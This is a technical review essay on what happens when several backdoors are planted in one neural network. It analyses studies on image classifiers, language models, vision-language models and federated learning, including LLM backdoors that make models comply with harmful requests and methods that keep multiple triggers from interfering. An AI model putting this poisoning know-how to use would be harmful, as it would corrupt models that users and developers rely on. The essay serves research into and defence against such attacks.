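Their formal account divides the classifier into a feature extractor and a final linear layer. The "backdoor region" is the set of feature points that the final layer assigns to the target class. The "backdoor direction" $d$ is the average shift $\Delta$ that the original trigger causes in the features, scaled to length 1. They assume that for most images, the trigger's shift has a large component along $d$. The final layer's weights for the target class also have a large component along $d$, so a shift in that direction raises the target's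 score and has little effect on the other classes. The feature extractor compresses its input, so many different pixel changes can produce the same shift.

The networks in these experiments reduce a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers to 512 features. Every image therefore has at least 2,560 independent directions in which a very small change to its pixels leaves the features the same, to a first approximation.

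Abad and colleagues call this a proof that backdoor training inevitably produces alternative triggers, but it is better described as an argument from plausible assumptions. The paper states no theorem, and its point about compression applies equally to a network without a backdoor.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two network designs and four kinds of trigger. In one test, Abad and colleagues moved the features of 100 clean CIFAR-10 images along $d$. The average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to about 90% when the features had moved 60% as far as the trigger would have moved them, and to nearly 100% at the full distance. So $d$ captures the trigger's effect on the final layer.

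They then searched for pixel changes that would move each image's features along $d$, limiting each change to an eighth of the pixel's range. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the model assigned the target label to the resulting images 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the planted trigger. For the warping trigger WaNet, the alternative patterns succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 60% for the original. The lowest result in the main tests was 63%, on TinyImageNet. Two repair methods reduced the original triggers' attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 to between 8% and 21%, but new alternative patterns still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images.

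These tests show that the target class is easy to reach, but they don't establish that the backdoor made it so. Networks without a backdoor also misclassify adversarial examples, which are images with small, carefully computed changes to their pixels. Abad and colleagues checked that the original triggers had no effect on clean networks, but they did not run a search towards the target class on those networks. A standard search that ignored $d$ also succeeded on at least 93% of CIFAR-10 images for all four backdoors, with the same limit on pixel changes. Since the backdoor region includes everything that the network classifies as the target, it includes real airplanes when the target is "airplane". The network may process a photograph pushed into this region more like an airplane than like a triggered image.

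The alternative triggers were also specific to each image. An attacker's second trigger is normally a single pattern or rule applied to every image, and it has to work on images that weren't used to design it. The experiments therefore don't show how often an independently chosen trigger would activate an existing backdoor.

Another test suggests that this would rarely happen by accident. When Abad and colleagues changed the pixels to cause any error, the backdoor's target was among the least common wrong answers, accounting for about 1% of them in the WaNet model on CIFAR-10. The target was therefore not the nearest wrong answer for most images, even though a directed search could reach it.

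Each of these models held one backdoor, so any conclusion about a second backdoor is an inference. If the second trigger moves the features along $d$ and has the same target as the first, it may work almost immediately, without the network learning a separate rule for it. If it has a different target, the network must stop treating it as the first trigger, which corresponds to the opposed case in the linear example. If it moves the features in an unrelated direction, the first backdoor should have little effect on it.

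### A trigger that nobody planted

Iwahana and colleagues' proposed defence provides a more direct test. They add their own backdoor with the trigger "BadMagic", then train the model to refuse when that trigger appears, hoping that this will also remove an unknown backdoor. Before adding their backdoor, they tested "BadMagic" on models that held only the unknown one. The table shows the share of 99 harmful requests that each model complied with.

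| Planted trigger | Llama, no trigger | Llama, BadMagic | Qwen, no trigger | Qwen, BadMagic | Mistral, no trigger | Mistral, BadMagic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random letters | 5.1 | 33.3 | 14.1 | 34.3 | 4.0 | 12.1 |
| Shakespearean style | 2.0 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9.1 |
| Sentence structure | 3.0 | 5.1 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 3.0 | 9.1 |

Each request accounts for about one percentage point, so the small differences mean little. The effect in the first row is much larger for Llama and Qwen. A model that had learned to comply after one meaningless string also complied fairly often after another that doesn't resemble it. In the other rows, "BadMagic" had much less effect on models with a style or structure trigger, so it is unlikely that it simply confuses models into complying.

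This result also depends on the target. In a second task, the backdoor made Mistral begin its answers with a fixed insult. The random-letter trigger worked on every test input, but "BadMagic" had no effect until Iwahana and colleagues planted it. This may be because the model can already answer harmful requests, so a weak effect is enough to stop it from refusing, while a fixed insult requires a more specific change.

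Removing the "BadMagic" backdoor then weakened the others. When both backdoors were planted together, the unknown trigger's ASR fell from 52–90% to about 3% or less. Some of this drop could come from the extra training on refusals. But on a Llama model with the Shakespearean trigger, fine-tuning on ordinary refusals reduced ASR only from 93% to 88%, whereas planting and removing "BadMagic" reduced it to 7%. This is good evidence that the two backdoors relied on something in common. The effect was much weaker when the removed backdoor had a different task.

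Several triggers with one target may also make a backdoor too broad. Qwen complied with 7% to 10% of harmful requests that had no trigger when it had "BadMagic" and one unknown backdoor, and with 42% when it had "BadMagic" and three unknown backdoors. Training on four kinds of trigger may have taught the model to comply more generally. The harmful answers in the training data could also have weakened its refusals independently of the triggers, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

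### Three triggers that do not seem to interfere

*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* seems to support a different conclusion. It used three triggers, "James Bond", "Martin King" and "Paris France", to flip labels in sentiment and toxicity tasks. Each trigger had 150 poisoned examples, a 3% poisoning rate, whether it was used alone or with the others, so dilution was not a factor.

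| Phrase | LLaMA 3.2-3B, alone | LLaMA, together | Gemma 2-2B, alone | Gemma, together | Qwen 2.5-3B, alone | Qwen, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 89.5 | 88.2 | 98.6 | 98.8 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Martin King | 90.1 | 90.2 | 95.9 | 96.5 | 90.9 | 92.3 |
| Paris France | 91.7 | 91.5 | 94.4 | 94.9 | 91.2 | 90.7 |
| Tom Jerry (not planted) | 19.9 | 21.0 | 20.1 | 21.7 | 18.8 | 18.4 |

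The differences are too small to interpret, because two runs of what appears to be the same set-up differ by more than any of the changes in the table. LLaMA trained only on "James Bond" reached 89.5% here and 86.8% in another experiment in the same paper.

The "Tom Jerry" row is the most informative. It shows how often the model gives the target label anyway, about 20% of the time. Planting three two-word names barely changed that figure, so the models recognised the planted phrases fairly specifically and did not learn to flip the label after any pair of names.

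The paper also claims that triggers with similar embeddings reinforce one another. The test used models trained on "James Bond" together with other two-word triggers whose embeddings were close to, moderately close to or far from its own. The results for LLaMA are below.

| Test phrase | "James Bond" only | With near triggers | With moderately near triggers | With far triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
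| James Bond | 86.8 | 88.2 | 88.5 | 88.2 |
| James | 42.7 | 70.9 | 52.1 | 43.0 |
| Bond | 40.8 | 51.8 | 46.4 | 44.8 |
| James and Bond, 20 tokens apart | 43.7 | 86.4 | 65.3 | 45.7 |

The full phrase worked equally well in all three groups. Similarity mattered only when the phrase was incomplete or split up. The far triggers also added poisoned examples but brought almost no gain, so the larger number of examples alone doesn't explain the difference. The model seems to have learned a looser rule from similar triggers such as "Jim Bar" and "John Land", which accepts names of roughly the right kind in roughly the right order.

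A looser rule can activate the backdoor when the attacker doesn't intend it to. With near triggers, the word "James" alone produced the target in 71% of cases, so a review that mentioned an actor called James would often get the wrong label. The reinforcement in this experiment is therefore closer to a loss of precision than to a strengthening of the planted trigger.

### Do the triggers occupy separate regions?

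*Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* infers from the unchanged ASRs that the triggers occupy distinct regions of the model's internal space that do not conflict, but it did not measure this. All three triggers were meant to cause the same kind of label flip, so they could have shared a region and worked just as well. The linear example also predicts this, because similar triggers with the same target need hardly more weight than one trigger. The paper itself proposes a shared representation for the near triggers.

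The measurements by Iwahana and colleagues are evidence against complete separation, at least for backdoors with the same target. Two 2026 papers on language models add to this evidence. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, the models held eight backdoors, and removing one could suppress others that the procedure had not targeted. However, the paper notes that all the triggers had a similar format, so the models may have learned to ignore that format. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied two triggers, one that switches the output to French and one that switches it to German. Copying activations from runs with a real trigger into runs with a fake one showed which attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens) mattered. The important heads for the two triggers overlapped, although the target languages differed.

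*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) followed triggers through the layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The existing backdoor added a word to the start of the answer, and two new ones produced a different fixed phrase. The triggers took varied paths through the intermediate layers, but in the final layer the new triggers lay close to the old one. The evidence is a two-dimensional plot of a much higher-dimensional space, and such plots can distort distances. Triggers that look close in the plot may still differ in a direction the model uses to choose the output.

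The early layers may recognise each trigger separately, and the later layers may use some of the same computations for different triggers to change the output. That would explain why "Tom Jerry" did nothing even though removing one backdoor can weaken another. It would also mean that an unchanged ASR is weak evidence about whether the backdoors are separate. A better test is to give the triggers different targets, since the model then has to preserve information about which trigger was present.

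### Confusion between triggers with different targets

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *MTAttack*, ran such a test on vision-language models, which take an image and write text about it. Each trigger was a pattern in the image, and each target was a different idea that the caption had to contain. They measured ASR and cross-activation, which is how often the caption contained another trigger's target. The table shows the results for the model LLaVA-1.5 on the Flickr30K photographs. ReFool imitates a reflection, VL-Trojan uses a computed pattern, and the last row shows the paper's own method.

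| Type of trigger | One target: ASR | Two targets: ASR | Two: wrong target | Four targets: ASR | Four: wrong target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint picture (Blended) | 99.8 | 95.5 | 4.5 | 92.4 | 7.4 |
| Stripes (SIG) | 93.0 | 51.1 | 45.4 | 27.9 | 69.4 |
| Reflection (ReFool) | 97.9 | 68.0 | 29.0 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Computed pattern (VL-Trojan) | 99.9 | 94.8 | 5.1 | 92.2 | 7.7 |
| Separated patterns (MTAttack) | 99.9 | 98.5 | 1.6 | 98.1 | 1.9 |

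The stripe triggers are the clearest case of cross-activation in this literature. With four targets, 97% of the captions contained one of the targets, but only 28% contained the correct one. A model that detected stripes and then picked a target at random would be right 25% of the time. With two targets, the attack success rate was 51%, close to the 50% expected from a random choice.

Wang and colleagues attribute the confusion to overlap in the image encoder, the part of the model that turns a picture into features. Their plots show that the encoder mixes together the features of images with different triggers. In their setting, developers freeze the pre-trained encoder, so fine-tuning cannot separate these features. This is close to the linear example with fixed features and opposed targets. A network trained from scratch has more freedom to learn features that distinguish the triggers.

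The MTAttack patterns were chosen to form separate groups in the encoder's features, and they avoided most of the confusion. But it is hard to tell from the paper's comparison how much the separation contributed. With four targets on COCO, a different set of photographs, the ASR was 98.8% when the method only pushed the groups apart, 98.5% when it only made each group compact, and 99.4% when it did both. The faint pictures had also done fairly well without any such design, presumably because the encoder could already distinguish them.

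The benefit of separation is clearer when the images are damaged. With JPEG compression, VL-Trojan's ASR for four targets dropped from 92% to 35%, and 63% of the captions contained the wrong target. The backdoors still fired on almost every image, but the model often confused the triggers. The MTAttack patterns kept an ASR of 96%. In terms of the linear example, the compressed VL-Trojan patterns may have differed too little for the model to keep their targets separate.

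The results for another model, Qwen2.5-VL, are less useful. On Flickr30K, the faint picture reached only 27% with a single target and VL-Trojan only 4%, so their low scores with more targets can't be attributed to interference. WaNet reached 94% with one target, and with two, the right and wrong targets each scored 49%. But the quality score for captions of clean images was 2.5 in the two-target run, compared with about 80 for models that still described images well. The model was probably writing one of the two targets for almost every image, with or without a trigger.

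Results from a July 2026 preprint, which has not been peer-reviewed, suggest that text triggers can be very specific or hardly specific at all. The experiments used CodeGen-350M, a small model that writes Python code, and two sets of triggers. One set was three fixed comments in the code. The other was five edits to the code itself, such as renaming a variable or adding a line that does nothing. The total poisoning rate was 5% in both cases.

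On average, a comment produced its own target 89% of the time and each of the other targets 0.3% of the time. For the code edits, the figures were 29% and 23%. Each comment had more examples, because three comments shared the budget that was split among five code edits, but this can't explain the gap, since the comments still had an average ASR of 83% at a total rate of 1%, with about 59 examples each.

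The confusion figures for the code edits are less precise than they look. The five edits had only three different targets, so the table counts some correct outputs as confusion and omits some real confusion between edits that share a target. The model also produced a malicious output for 17.5% of ordinary code, so part of the 23% was not a response to any trigger.

Models with a single code edit avoid the problem of shared targets. Most of them responded to their own trigger 45% to 63% of the time and to edits they had never seen 35% to 55% of the time. The proposed explanation is that they learned to respond to unusual code in general. This fits the numbers, but confirming it would require a comparison with the same models' responses to unedited code. The preprint treats the model trained on renamed functions as an exception because it rarely responded to the other edits. However, it responded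 to its own trigger only 5% of the time in that test, so its low response to other edits is weak evidence that it could tell them apart from its trigger. Even models trained on a single comment were not perfectly specific, and responded to an ordinary English paraphrase of it 14.5% to 22% of the time.

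## Whether the backdoors want the same output

A network that confuses two triggers still gives the right output if both triggers have the same target. Datta and Shadbolt tested how much this matters by using the same triggers first with different targets and then with one shared target. Their study also reports some of the worst failures of parallel planting.

### A hundred attackers and one training set

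Each attacker in the study had a trigger made of randomly chosen pixels, each set to a random colour. The perturbation rate, $\varepsilon$, is the chance that any given pixel belongs to the trigger, and it measures the trigger's strength. At $\varepsilon = 0.55$, coloured noise covers a little over half of the picture.

The first comparison used this strength, random targets, a ResNet-18 and four ten-class datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), and CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (photographs of objects). All figures are percentages.

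| Dataset | ASR, 1 attacker | Mean ASR, 100 attackers | Standard deviation across the 100 | Validation accuracy, 1 attacker | Validation accuracy, 100 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 27.5 | 22.2 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| SVHN | 98.1 | 12.3 | 19.1 | 92.1 | 91.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8 | 12.1 | 14.0 | 84.5 | 84.6 |
| STL-10 | 100.0 | 12.6 | 15.4 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

If the appendix describes what Datta and Shadbolt ran, this collapse is due to interference rather than dilution. According to the appendix, the largest planned number of attackers determines each one's share of the data, so a lone attacker has no more poisoned images than each of the hundred. The listed rate is 0.44% of the data per attacker, or 264 images on CIFAR-10. At the same rate, each SVHN attacker would have had about 2,800 images, and the mean ASR there was still 12.3%. The formula in the main text, however, divides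 the attackers' share of the data by their number, which would make dilution part of the cause.

The total amount of poisoning changes from 0.44% of the data to 44%, which makes the validation accuracy hard to understand. The paper describes a validation set that includes triggered images with their poisoned labels. If 44% of that set carried triggers and the network gave the intended label to only 12% of those, its accuracy could not have been much above 60%. The reported accuracy is 84.6%, so probably either the validation images were mostly clean or the total poisoning was lower than the settings imply.

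Datta and Shadbolt conclude that a trigger in a model with many backdoors produces a random label. The average ASRs mostly fit this, but their spread is too large. Each CIFAR-10 attacker held out roughly 96 images for testing. If every triggered image received an independent random label, the standard deviation of the ASRs would be about three percentage points, but it was 14. The network must have assigned certain classes more often, either for noisy images in general or for particular triggers. Some attackers happened to be targeting those classes.

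### The same triggers with one target or several

The central comparison used five attackers on CIFAR-10, each of whom poisoned 0.5% of the data, or about 300 images. In one condition, each attacker had a different target (airplane, bird, deer, frog or ship). In another, two attackers shared the target "deer", and in the last, all five did. The table gives the mean ASR (%) and the range across the five attackers.

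| Trigger strength $\varepsilon$ | Five different targets | Two attackers share a target | One shared target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 14.6 (3.9–36.3) | 17.5 (6.9–30.4) | 38.2 (29.9–50.4) |
| 0.55 | 6.6 (1.8–14.6) | 20.5 (4.8–62.2) | 93.7 (89.3–97.6) |
| 0.95 | 31.3 (0.0–75.9) | 19.4 (0.0–81.2) | 98.4 (91.8–100.0) |

At the middle strength, five backdoors that failed with different targets all succeeded at least 89% of the time when they shared one, with the same triggers and the same number of images. The result held with 100 attackers at that strength. The mean ASR was 20.4% when the attackers split equally among the five targets and 99.8% when they all chose "deer".

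When the backdoors share a target, the network can succeed by learning only that noise means "deer", without telling one noise pattern from another. When the targets differ, it has to learn the individual patterns. The results for 100 attackers look as if it failed to do so. If the network detects that an image carries a trigger but has to guess among five equally common targets, the average ASR is 20%, almost exactly the reported figure. In a further run, 40 attackers wanted "deer" and 20 each wanted "bird", "frog" and "ship". Guessing in proportion to these numbers gives $0.4^2 + 3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.28$, or 28%, compared with a reported mean of 30.8%.

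The runs with five attackers fit less well. At $\varepsilon = 0.55$ with different targets, the five ASRs add up to only 33%. The network may have treated all five triggers alike, in which case about two-thirds of the triggered images received labels that no attacker wanted. Or it may have distinguished the triggers but attached them to the wrong targets, for example by giving "ship" for the bird trigger. Telling these apart would require a table of every trigger against every target, which the study doesn't include. At $\varepsilon = 0.95$, the five ASRs add up to 156%. The network must have distinguished at least some of these strongest triggers, because if it had treated them all alike, the shares of images it assigned to the five target classes could not add up to more than 100%.

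Sharing a target with only some of the other attackers didn't help. At $\varepsilon = 0.55$, the two attackers that shared "deer" reached 16.4% and 8.3%. An attacker with a target of its own reached 62.2%, up from 3.4% for the same trigger when all the targets differed. Each condition seems to be a single training run, so differences this large for one attacker may be due to chance. The gain from full agreement is much better supported, because all five attackers improved and the gain appeared again with a hundred attackers.

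In a defence from the same paper, the defender added images with twenty random triggers of its own before training and kept their correct labels, so that noise no longer always meant "deer". The mean ASR for the shared target fell from 93.7% to 27.4%. This drop would be expected if the network had learned a general rule about noise, but the defence could also have weakened five separately learned rules. Showing the network a noise pattern that no attacker had planted would have been a cleaner test.

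The earlier preprint, *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, found that sharing a target helped less. With four attackers on CIFAR-10, the ASRs were 45% to 53% with a shared target and 15% to 25% with different ones, while each trigger alone reached at least 94%. The attackers split a fixed share of the data, but each still had well over a thousand triggered images, so a shortage of these images probably doesn't explain the lower ASRs.

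In the preprint, five attackers, all with the target "bird", raised from 0.2 to 0.9 a setting that controls both the share of images they poison and the size of their triggers. Their ASRs fell to between 7% and 8%. This is surprising, because about half of the pool now consisted of noisy images labeled "bird", and a network trained on such data should easily learn to associate noise with "bird". The preprint attributes the drop to attackers with the same target making one another's triggers less prominent within that class. The later study's 2022 results suggest the opposite, and neither paper explains the difference.

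### What changes when a trigger gets stronger

Datta and Shadbolt also report how similar the triggers were, as cosines between the pixel patterns. These follow almost entirely from $\varepsilon$. Treat each trigger as a list of pixel values that are zero outside the trigger and uniformly random between 0 and 1 inside it. Two independent triggers both cover a given pixel with probability $\varepsilon^2$, and the average product of two such values is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. The average square of one value is $\tfrac13$. Over many pixels, the cosine is therefore close to

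$$r \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2/4}{\varepsilon/3} = \frac{3\varepsilon}{4}.$$

This gives 0.11, 0.41 and 0.71 for the three strengths. The paper's measurements, converted from distances, are 0.10–0.18, 0.40–0.43 and 0.71–0.72.

So stronger triggers are always more similar to each other. They are also easier to see, since they cover more of the picture. With a shared target, ASR rose from 38% to 98% as the triggers got stronger, which similarity would explain in the linear example. But a faint trigger is harder to learn even by itself, and without a single-trigger run at each strength, we can't tell how much of the rise this explains. With different targets, the linear example predicts that ASR falls as similarity grows. ASR fell from 14.6% to 6.6% and then rose to 31.3%, perhaps because visibility eventually outweighed similarity. These results can't be used to separate the two effects. An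 experimenter would have to hold $\varepsilon$ fixed and vary how many pixels the triggers share.

The cosine is also a doubtful measure of similarity here, because most of the 0.71 comes from pixel values never being negative. If we measure brightness relative to mid-grey instead, two independent noise patterns have a cosine near zero, however dense they are.

### Orthogonal triggers

Datta and Shadbolt suspected that random triggers sometimes collide, so they built a second set of triggers as dissimilar as possible. They transformed a random pattern with a different orthogonal matrix for each attacker. Most of the triggers had a cosine similarity near zero with the first attacker's trigger.

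These triggers failed even when every attacker wanted the same output. With five attackers at $\varepsilon = 0.55$, attack success rates were 14.2% to 15.2% when the attackers shared a target and 8.8% to 11.6% when their targets differed. The tests included images that already belonged to the target class, so a trigger with no effect would have scored about 10%. With 100 attackers and a shared target, the mean rate was only 23.8%.

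This was a different kind of failure, because the network had mostly not learned the orthogonal triggers. With the five orthogonal triggers and a shared target, it still classified 55% to 59% of triggered images correctly. With the random triggers, it classified 10% to 11% correctly, about the share of images that really showed deer. With 100 attackers and different targets, the orthogonal triggers had a mean ASR of 10.0% and a standard deviation of 3.6 points, about what chance alone would produce if the triggers did nothing.

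The orthogonal triggers may have failed because the network could not learn them even one at a time, so their failure doesn't show that dissimilar triggers cannot coexist. Datta and Shadbolt say that they checked that the random triggers worked for a lone attacker, but they mention no such check for the orthogonal ones. The transformation may also have made the triggers much fainter. The formula in the appendix multiplies the trigger pixel by pixel with the orthogonal matrix, and a typical entry in a random 32-by-32 orthogonal matrix has a size of about 0.18. If the experiments followed this formula, the triggers changed each pixel by only a fraction of the original amount.

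### The model-size sweep

Datta and Shadbolt concluded that a network's failure to hold several backdoors doesn't depend on its capacity. They repeated the experiment with up to 1,000 attackers on ten networks, from a small convolutional network with 15,722 parameters to VGG-11 with 128.8 million. With only five attackers, the mean ASR had already fallen below 40%, and it varied little between networks.

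There is good evidence against a simple shortage of capacity. The largest network had about 8,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, and five rules for recognising noise patterns should use very little of its capacity. But the sweep compared networks by parameter count and didn't measure how many backdoors each could hold after thorough training. With a single attacker, the larger networks had lower ASRs than the smaller ones, perhaps because the training procedure was the same for all of them and suited the larger ones less well. The sweep therefore doesn't show that a large network would fail under a better procedure.

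### Two theorems

The paper offers two theorems to explain its results, with "proof sketches" rather than full proofs. In the first, it claims that as the number of attackers approaches infinity, the network's prediction for a triggered input becomes equally likely to be any class, so the ASR tends to one divided by the number of classes. It argues that the sum of very many different perturbations behaves like random noise, and that a network trained on random noise gives random answers.

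The proof relies on strong assumptions. One step uses a linear model and a loss equal to the output minus the label. Another splits the loss into a part for the clean image and a part for the trigger, as if the network processed the two separately. The proof also adds all the attackers' perturbations together, although each poisoned image in the experiments carried only one trigger. The theorem sets no condition on the targets, but its argument about random answers only works if they differ. Taken literally, it predicts that the attacks fail even when every attacker targets "deer", whereas the paper reports a 99.8% success rate for 100 such attackers.

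The second theorem says that a network of fixed size has room for only a limited number of subnetworks, and that training admits a backdoor's subnetwork only if this lowers the total loss. Let $L_0$ be the loss on the clean data, $L_i$ the loss on attacker $i$'s triggered images and $\phi$ a proposed change to the weights. Training accepts the change if

$$L_0(\theta+\phi)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i(\theta+\phi) \;<\; L_0(\theta)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}L_i(\theta).$$

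A change that helps several attackers is more likely to pass this test than one that helps a single attacker and hurts the rest. Attackers can therefore improve their chances by poisoning more data or by choosing triggers and targets compatible with the others'. This fits the benefit of a shared target. It also fits another of the paper's experiments, in which attackers who raised their poisoning rate changed how success was distributed among the attackers but not the average success.

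The theorem assumes that each backdoor has its own separable subnetwork, that the network has already learned the clean task, and that training accepts or rejects each change as a whole, whereas ordinary training makes many small changes to all the weights at once. The theorem doesn't prove that far fewer backdoors are learned than there are attackers. That claim rests on the experiments. The assumptions can also be far from practice. For example, a supporting lemma assumes that each backdoor raises the loss on a clean image as much as it lowers the loss on a triggered one. A backdoor would then need more than twice as many triggered images as clean ones to be learned through the quantity of poison alone, but in the experiments, a lone attacker with 0.44% of the data reached 89.8%.

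As further support, Datta and Shadbolt compared the weights of small networks trained with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attackers. The weights for 10, 100 and 1,000 attackers were close together but far from those for one attacker. They infer that the network didn't add a new subnetwork for each new attacker. This is a reasonable inference, but it doesn't show that limited capacity was the reason, and the model-size sweep suggests that it wasn't. In the appendix, they note that if the triggers really were distinct, attack success should depend on capacity, but it didn't. They take this to mean that the network's features for the triggers collide even when the pixel patterns are far apart.

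### Why other studies find that backdoors coexist

Many studies that plant backdoors in parallel report little or no interference, including some in which the backdoors have different targets. The table compares the two noise studies with the ten triggers of Li and colleagues, all on CIFAR-10. The ASRs are averages in per cent.

| Study | Triggers | Backdoors | Images per backdoor | ASR, different targets | ASR, one target |
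|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and Shadbolt | Random pixels, $\varepsilon = 0.55$ | 5 | About 300 | 6.6 | 93.7 |
| Datta and Shadbolt | Random pixels, $\varepsilon = 0.55$ | 100 | About 300 | 20.4 | 99.8 |
| *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* | Sparser random pixels | 4 | Over 1,000 | 19.7 | 48.5 |
| Li and colleagues | Ten different kinds | 10 | 500 | 86.4 | 98.5 |

Neither the number of backdoors nor the number of images can explain the disagreement. Five backdoors failed in one study, while ten mostly worked in another. With only 50 images each, the ten triggers still averaged 66% with random targets, far more than the noise triggers reached with 300.

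The type of trigger is a better explanation. Stripes, a colour filter and a warped outline differ in ways that a network can detect almost anywhere in a picture, whereas five patterns of random coloured pixels differ only in which pixels have which colours. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, and ResNet-18 averages the results over all positions before it chooses a class. After this averaging, two patterns of equally dense noise may look much the same. Among the ten triggers, the only two that did badly with random targets were a checkerboard and an altered copy of it, which supports this explanation. The stripe triggers that Wang and colleagues gave to a vision-language model also support it, since they produced the right target about as often as a random guess. Alex and colleagues used triggers of several kinds, each with its own target, and found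 that the average ASR stayed high.

Results from face recognition fit the same pattern. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) edited a network's weights directly to plant backdoors that caused errors only on specific people. Each backdoor's trigger was a person's face, and face-recognition networks already separate faces from one another. With ten backdoors in one model, the lowest ASR was 96.4%, and each backdoor's ASR stayed within about one point of its value when planted alone. The network's ordinary accuracy fell from 99.35% to 98.87%.

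*Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models* (2024) put up to ten backdoors, each with its own trigger, into text-to-image models. One series of tests used a fixed image as the target, another used a picture in the style of Van Gogh, and a third mixed the two kinds of target in one model. Performance declined only slightly in all three. These tests are milder than one with ten different targets, because a model with only two kinds of target can confuse many of its triggers and still give the right output. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* has the same limitation, because its three trigger phrases all flipped labels in the same way.

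The decline in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* doesn't bear on this comparison, because its backdoors respond to single chosen inputs and have no general trigger.

Differences in training may also explain part of the disagreement. Datta and Shadbolt trained for about 30 epochs with a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 0.001. Li and colleagues trained their convolutional networks for 60 epochs, starting with a learning rate of 0.1. They reported about 95% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Datta and Shadbolt reported about 85% validation accuracy. A network might learn early that noise is unusual but learn to tell noise patterns apart only much later, so short training would hurt backdoors with different targets most. Nobody has trained the random-pixel triggers on the longer schedule. If doing so raised their ASRs, the earlier low ASRs would be due to incomplete learning rather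 than a lasting conflict. If the ASRs stayed near 20% and each trigger's outputs were spread over all five classes, the network would be unable to tell the patterns apart.

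## Competition for the same neurons and weights

A network that can tell two triggers apart still has to store both backdoors in one set of weights. Two backdoors are in parameter conflict when they require opposite changes to the same weights, and comparing their gradients shows whether they do.

### When training one backdoor harms another

Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the losses of two backdoors, and let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be their gradients at the current weights $\theta$. A training step of size $s$ on backdoor 2 moves the weights to $\theta - s g_2$. For a small step, the loss of backdoor 1 changes by

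$$\Delta L_1 \approx -s\,(g_1\cdot g_2).$$

Suppose both gradients have length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5, and $s=0.1$. The loss of backdoor 1 then rises by $-0.1\times(-0.5)=0.05$. With a positive cosine it would fall, and with perpendicular gradients it would stay about the same.

This describes a step on backdoor 2 alone, as in sequential planting. In parallel planting, each step follows both gradients, and the loss of backdoor 1 changes by $-s(\|g_1\|^2+g_1\cdot g_2)$. In the example, that is $-0.1\times(1-0.5)=-0.05$, so the loss falls half as fast as it would if backdoor 1 were trained alone. At the same angle, it would rise only if $g_2$ were more than twice as long as $g_1$. Opposed gradients therefore slow parallel training, but they stop a backdoor from being learned only if the other gradient is also much longer.

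The rule also fails for large steps. The next term in the approximation is $\tfrac{1}{2}s^2\,g_2^{\top}H_1g_2$, where $H_1$ describes how sharply $L_1$ curves. If the curvature along $g_2$ is 1, this term adds only 0.005 at $s=0.1$. But making the step 100 times larger multiplies the first term by 100 and the second by 10,000. A large enough step can therefore ruin a backdoor even if the two gradients are perpendicular. This matters in federated learning, where attackers often scale up their updates before sending them.

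A linear classifier shows where a negative product comes from. As before, let the score be $w\cdot x$, with a positive score meaning "airplane" ($y=1$) and a negative one "ship" ($y=-1$). With the usual logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-y\,w\cdot x})$, the gradient for one example is $-p\,y\,x$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. If the features of a triggered input are simply the trigger's vector, with length 1, and the two triggers have cosine $r$, then

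$$g_1\cdot g_2 = p_1\,p_2\,y_1\,y_2\,r.$$

For opposed targets, $y_1y_2=-1$, so the product is negative whenever the triggers are similar. Before training, both probabilities are 0.5, so at $r=0.9$ the product is −0.225 for opposed targets and +0.225 for a shared target. The same effect, viewed here one step at a time, made the weight vector so long for similar triggers with opposed targets.

The formula also shows two limits of the cosine as a measure of conflict. First, as the network learns a backdoor, $p$ and the gradient shrink but the cosine stays the same, so even a cosine of −0.9 does little harm when both gradients are tiny. Second, the cosine depends on the photograph under the trigger. If two inputs each add a different trigger to the features of the same photograph, and these three vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the inputs have a cosine of 0.5. With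 opposed targets, their gradients then have a cosine of −0.5, even though the triggers have nothing in common.

### Three attackers in a federated model

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Infighting in the Dark*, tested independent attackers with different targets. A hundred clients trained a ResNet-18, and the server picked ten of them at random in each round. After 2,000 rounds, three of the clients attacked for 100 rounds. Each attacker used a different faint picture, blended over the whole image, as its trigger.

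The table shows the three attackers' final mean attack success rate (ASR) and the gap between the best and worst attacker, both in per cent. The first four methods use fixed triggers and differ in how the attackers train. In the last two, the attackers adapt their triggers to the model. Mirage is the paper's own method.

| Method | CIFAR-10, mean | CIFAR-10, gap | CIFAR-100, mean | CIFAR-100, gap | GTSRB, mean | GTSRB, gap |
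|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 31.88 | 87.68 | 32.62 | 94.31 | 33.32 | 98.24 |
| PGD | 31.25 | 92.78 | 32.28 | 93.89 | 33.10 | 98.80 |
| Neurotoxin | 52.99 | 90.29 | 32.62 | 97.05 | 38.39 | 95.79 |
| Chameleon | 39.65 | 79.98 | 24.07 | 27.50 | 45.62 | 87.06 |
| A3FL | 99.52 | 0.23 | 98.67 | 2.47 | 99.63 | 0.49 |
| Mirage | 99.54 | 0.27 | 99.05 | 0.77 | 99.73 | 0.48 |

The mean and the gap are enough to work out roughly what each attacker achieved. For the plain attack on CIFAR-100, the three ASRs add up to $3\times32.62=97.86$. If the worst is $b$ and the middle one $m$, the best is $b+94.31$, so

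$$2b+m = 97.86-94.31 = 3.55.$$

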